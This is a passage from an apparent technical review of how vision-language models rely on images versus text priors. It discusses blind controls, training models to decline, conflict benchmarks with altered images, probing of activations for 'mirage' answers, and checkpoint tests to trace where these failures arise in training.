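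We can't tell from any of these explanations what the model does when it has the picture. Suppose two models get the same score on the blind control, answering 50 of 100 questions correctly without images, and both answer 70 correctly with them. The first model uses the picture for every question and would change its answer if the picture changed. The second answers 50 questions from the text alone and uses the picture only for the rest. If someone altered all the pictures so that every correct answer changed, the first model would still get about 70 right, but the second would get about 20.

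Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the training loss never determines how a model should reply to them. The researchers paired each of 3,000 questions with four images: the right one, a black one, a different one of the same kind, and one from another domain. The model had to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others.

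They applied this training to ten models, some with several random seeds, after a separate stage that trained the projector to match questions with images. At the start, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45.0 to 88.2% of the cases without a suitable image. Afterwards, they did so in 2.9 to 18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original model's. Because the habit of answering without an image can largely disappear while accuracy with images hardly changes, it is weak evidence about how a model treats an image that it does have.

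One experiment used a loss that rewards the model only for assigning the answer a higher probability with the right image than with wrong ones. According to the paper's theory, a model that ignores images cannot minimise this loss. In practice, training with it barely changed the rate of unsupported answers. We would expect this if the models could already use images but had never learned to decline. The full training also made one model wrongly decline to answer 3.5 to 25.0% of questions with valid images across four runs.

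### Pictures that contradict the expected answer

A conflict test shows the model a picture in which the usual answer is wrong. The text and the picture then lead to different answers, so the test can distinguish the two imagined models above.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called ViLP. It has 300 questions with three generated images each. One image fits the answer the text suggests, and the other two require different answers. For example, "What's the tall animal with the longest neck shown?" suggests a giraffe, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel with an even longer neck. People answered about 98% correctly, while GPT-4o scored 66.17%.

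ViLP strengthens the prior by stating a misleading fact before each question, so a wrong answer might come from that statement rather than from knowledge stored in the model. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, avoided this problem by asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They altered pictures of familiar things, usually by one element, to produce three-legged birds, Adidas-style logos with four stripes and flags with an extra star. Five models, including Gemini-2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that fit the familiar version. Their accuracy on the three-legged birds was 1.01%.

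The question about legs does not name the animal, so a model has to recognise a chicken before it can give the usual answer of two. If the image showed a dog instead, the answer would probably change to four, so the models are grounded in the sense that they would pass an image swap with a different animal. They go wrong by relying on the kind of object and overlooking its details, much like a connector that conveys only "beach scene". Vo and colleagues found that blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the background contributed to the wrong answers. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which suggests that knowledge associated with the name also contributed.

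Poor counting is another possible cause. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't rule it out, because a model can answer those from memory. Most alterations add or remove one element, so a model that miscounts by one may happen to give the usual answer. One part of the test used newly invented grids in which a single cell broke the pattern. The models often answered as if that cell followed the pattern, and they couldn't have got this answer from knowledge outside the picture.

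A model with poor vision may even be more accurate on ordinary photographs if it follows its prior. Suppose it wrongly detects a third leg on 5% of normal chickens, and one chicken in 100,000 really has three. When it detects three legs, the chance that they are real is about one in 5,000. A conflict test can't show whether a model ignores the image or processes it and then discounts an unreliable detection.

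*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports newer scores on edited images and separates errors that match the expected answer from other errors. The table covers three of the paper's five domains. The few remaining answers were errors that did not match the expected answer.

| Model | Existence, right | Existence, expected answer | Counting, right | Counting, expected answer | Industry, right | Industry, expected answer |
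|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 36.5 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 36.2 | 19.5 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.9 | 62.1 | 14.8 | 83.2 | 51.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4 | 23.1 | 13.0 | 85.8 | 53.6 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.0 | 65.6 | 5.1 | 94.1 | 56.4 | 43.2 |

GPT-5 scored 15.1% on counting and 85.1% on industrial images, so a single conflict score is weak evidence about a model in general. The larger Qwen model was far better than the smaller one on existence and slightly worse on counting. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

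Models can also favor a picture when it conflicts with a written claim. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models that accept images, sound and text three contradictory pieces of evidence, such as a photograph of one animal, the call of a second and a sentence naming a third. They tested five models under four conditions, which varied whether the image and the sound were each presented directly or stated in words. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition, the most common answer followed the image. The models had no strong prior expectation about which animal was involved. A model may therefore favor a photograph over a sentence in its prompt, yet still answer from general knowledge when that conflicts with a detail in the photograph.

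### Probing for mirages inside the model

Behavioural tests compare answers, but two models can give the same answer for different internal reasons. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) aim to detect mirages in a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing an input.

They used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each benchmark question four times, then recorded the model's response to every version with and without the image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the with-image response "mirage-like". If, without the image, the model said it was unsure or could not answer, they labelled the with-image response "non-mirage-like". When different wordings of one question produced both labels, they kept one response of each kind as a matched pair. Both responses in a pair have the same image and almost the same question, so a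 probe cannot easily tell them apart by topic.

The mirage-like label is an indirect measure of whether a model used the image. A model that detects a fracture in an X-ray still gets the label if it would have guessed a fracture without the X-ray. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is a heuristic, since a single answer can't show whether the model relied on the image.

They trained linear probes on activations from Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. For an activation vector $h$, such a probe predicts the label with

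$$p(\text{mirage-like} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are trained and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. They probed four kinds of site in every layer: the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), the output of the feed-forward layer, the output of the attention layer, and each attention head within it. A second kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image.

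The text baseline was a naive Bayes classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the responses. If it had matched the probes' accuracy, the probes might have been detecting only wording. The table gives accuracy after training on matched pairs, with the probes applied to the residual stream. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Benchmark | Examples from pairs | Linear probe | Difference probe | Text baseline |
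|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD | 98 | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 48 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 18 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

The linear probes clearly beat the text baseline on VQA-RAD, but by only 1 to 3 points in two other rows. Ben-Levi and colleagues claim a consistent advantage at every site, but in their appendix the probe on Ovis's feed-forward outputs scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the text baseline's 66.7%. When they trained on all labelled examples instead of matched pairs, the text baseline beat the linear probe on the residual stream in every comparison, so the advantage depended on the matching. Some of the datasets are very small.

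The difference probes look much stronger, but their task is easier. The label depends on how the responses with and without the image compare, and the activations without the image probably came from the response without the image. If so, the probe received much of the information that determined the label. For the attention heads, the paper reports the best test accuracy among all heads and layers. This favours lucky results, though averaging over several data splits reduces the problem.

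### Two proposed kinds of mirage

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the question's wording and its own general knowledge without using visual information. In the second, which they call a spurious image, the model builds an internal representation of visual content that is not there and answers from that. Cleaning up the questions could reduce textual bias, but they argue it would not remove spurious images.

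Their main argument is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little useful text. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples on VQA-RAD needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They also measured what the question alone contributes to the probability of the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(q) = \log p(a^* \mid q) - \log p(a^* \mid q_0),$$

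where $q_0$ is a bare prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, which means that the question made the correct answer less probable.

If two mechanisms were interfering with each other on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, separating the questions that need an image from the others should have made the probes more accurate. Accuracy stayed between 58.0% and 61.4%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may differ about which questions need an image. The benchmarks also differ in length, subject and answer format, any of which could affect a probe. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis.

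### What a probe shows about cause

A successful linear probe shows that activations contain information related to the label and that a weighted sum can extract it. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to answer. For example, the activations might reflect how unusual a question's wording is, and the wording might affect whether the model declines when the image is missing. A probe could then predict the label even if the model used the image equally for questions with either label.

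To test causation, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect, as Lee and colleagues did when they added a "cat" direction to the image positions in GLM-5.2. One could shift an activation along the probe's direction $w$ and use right and wrong images to measure whether the image-specific gain falls, with random directions of the same length as controls. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not try this kind of intervention because they could not tell from the output whether a response with an image was a mirage. Swapping the image would give at least a partial measure of that.

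They also found no signal in the image encoder or the projection layers and left these out of the main analysis. The two members of a matched pair share the same image, and in these models the encoder and projection layers process it without access to the question. Their outputs are therefore identical for both members, so no probe could distinguish them, and the null result can't show whether the projection layers convey the image well.

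### From a finished model back to a training stage

Researchers who study finished models have blamed different training stages for similar failures. Vo and colleagues suspect that biases come from the language model's pretraining text. Luo and colleagues point to training that keeps the encoder and the language model frozen, which they say often preserves language biases. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore images during multimodal training because their prior knowledge is enough to predict the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute both of their proposed mechanisms to reinforcement learning. None of these groups compared the same model before and after the stage they blamed.

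A wrong answer about a three-legged chicken could come from a fault in the encoder, the connector or the language model. Researchers could narrow this down by training small classifiers to tell two legs from three using the outputs of the encoder, the connector and each layer of the language model. The classifiers would show where the information becomes hard to recover, but not which training stage caused the fault, because several stages may have trained the same part. With commercial models, outside researchers usually cannot see the activations these classifiers need.

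Testing a series of checkpoints could show when in training a shortcut appears. Developers would save the weights before and after each stage, and several times during it, then run the same tests on every checkpoint with no image, the wrong image, the right image and an altered image. Early checkpoints may not be able to follow a question's instructions, so comparing the log-probabilities of fixed answers would be better than scoring what the model writes.

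Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is tested on pictures of three-legged chickens. After the alignment stage, "three" is more probable than "two" by 0.5 log units. After instruction tuning, "two" is more probable by 1.0, and reinforcement learning doesn't change this. If a classifier can still count the legs from the connector's output at every stage, the language model probably stopped using that information during instruction tuning. If the classifier starts to fail after instruction tuning, the connector probably lost the information. If "two" was already more probable at the first checkpoint, the later stages didn't create the problem, though any of them might have failed to correct it.

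Even a clear change during one training stage would not show what caused it, because each stage brings new data, a new loss or learning rate, and often a different set of trainable weights. Developers could return to the checkpoint just before the change and repeat the stage, altering one of these factors, for example by removing questions that the model can answer from text alone.
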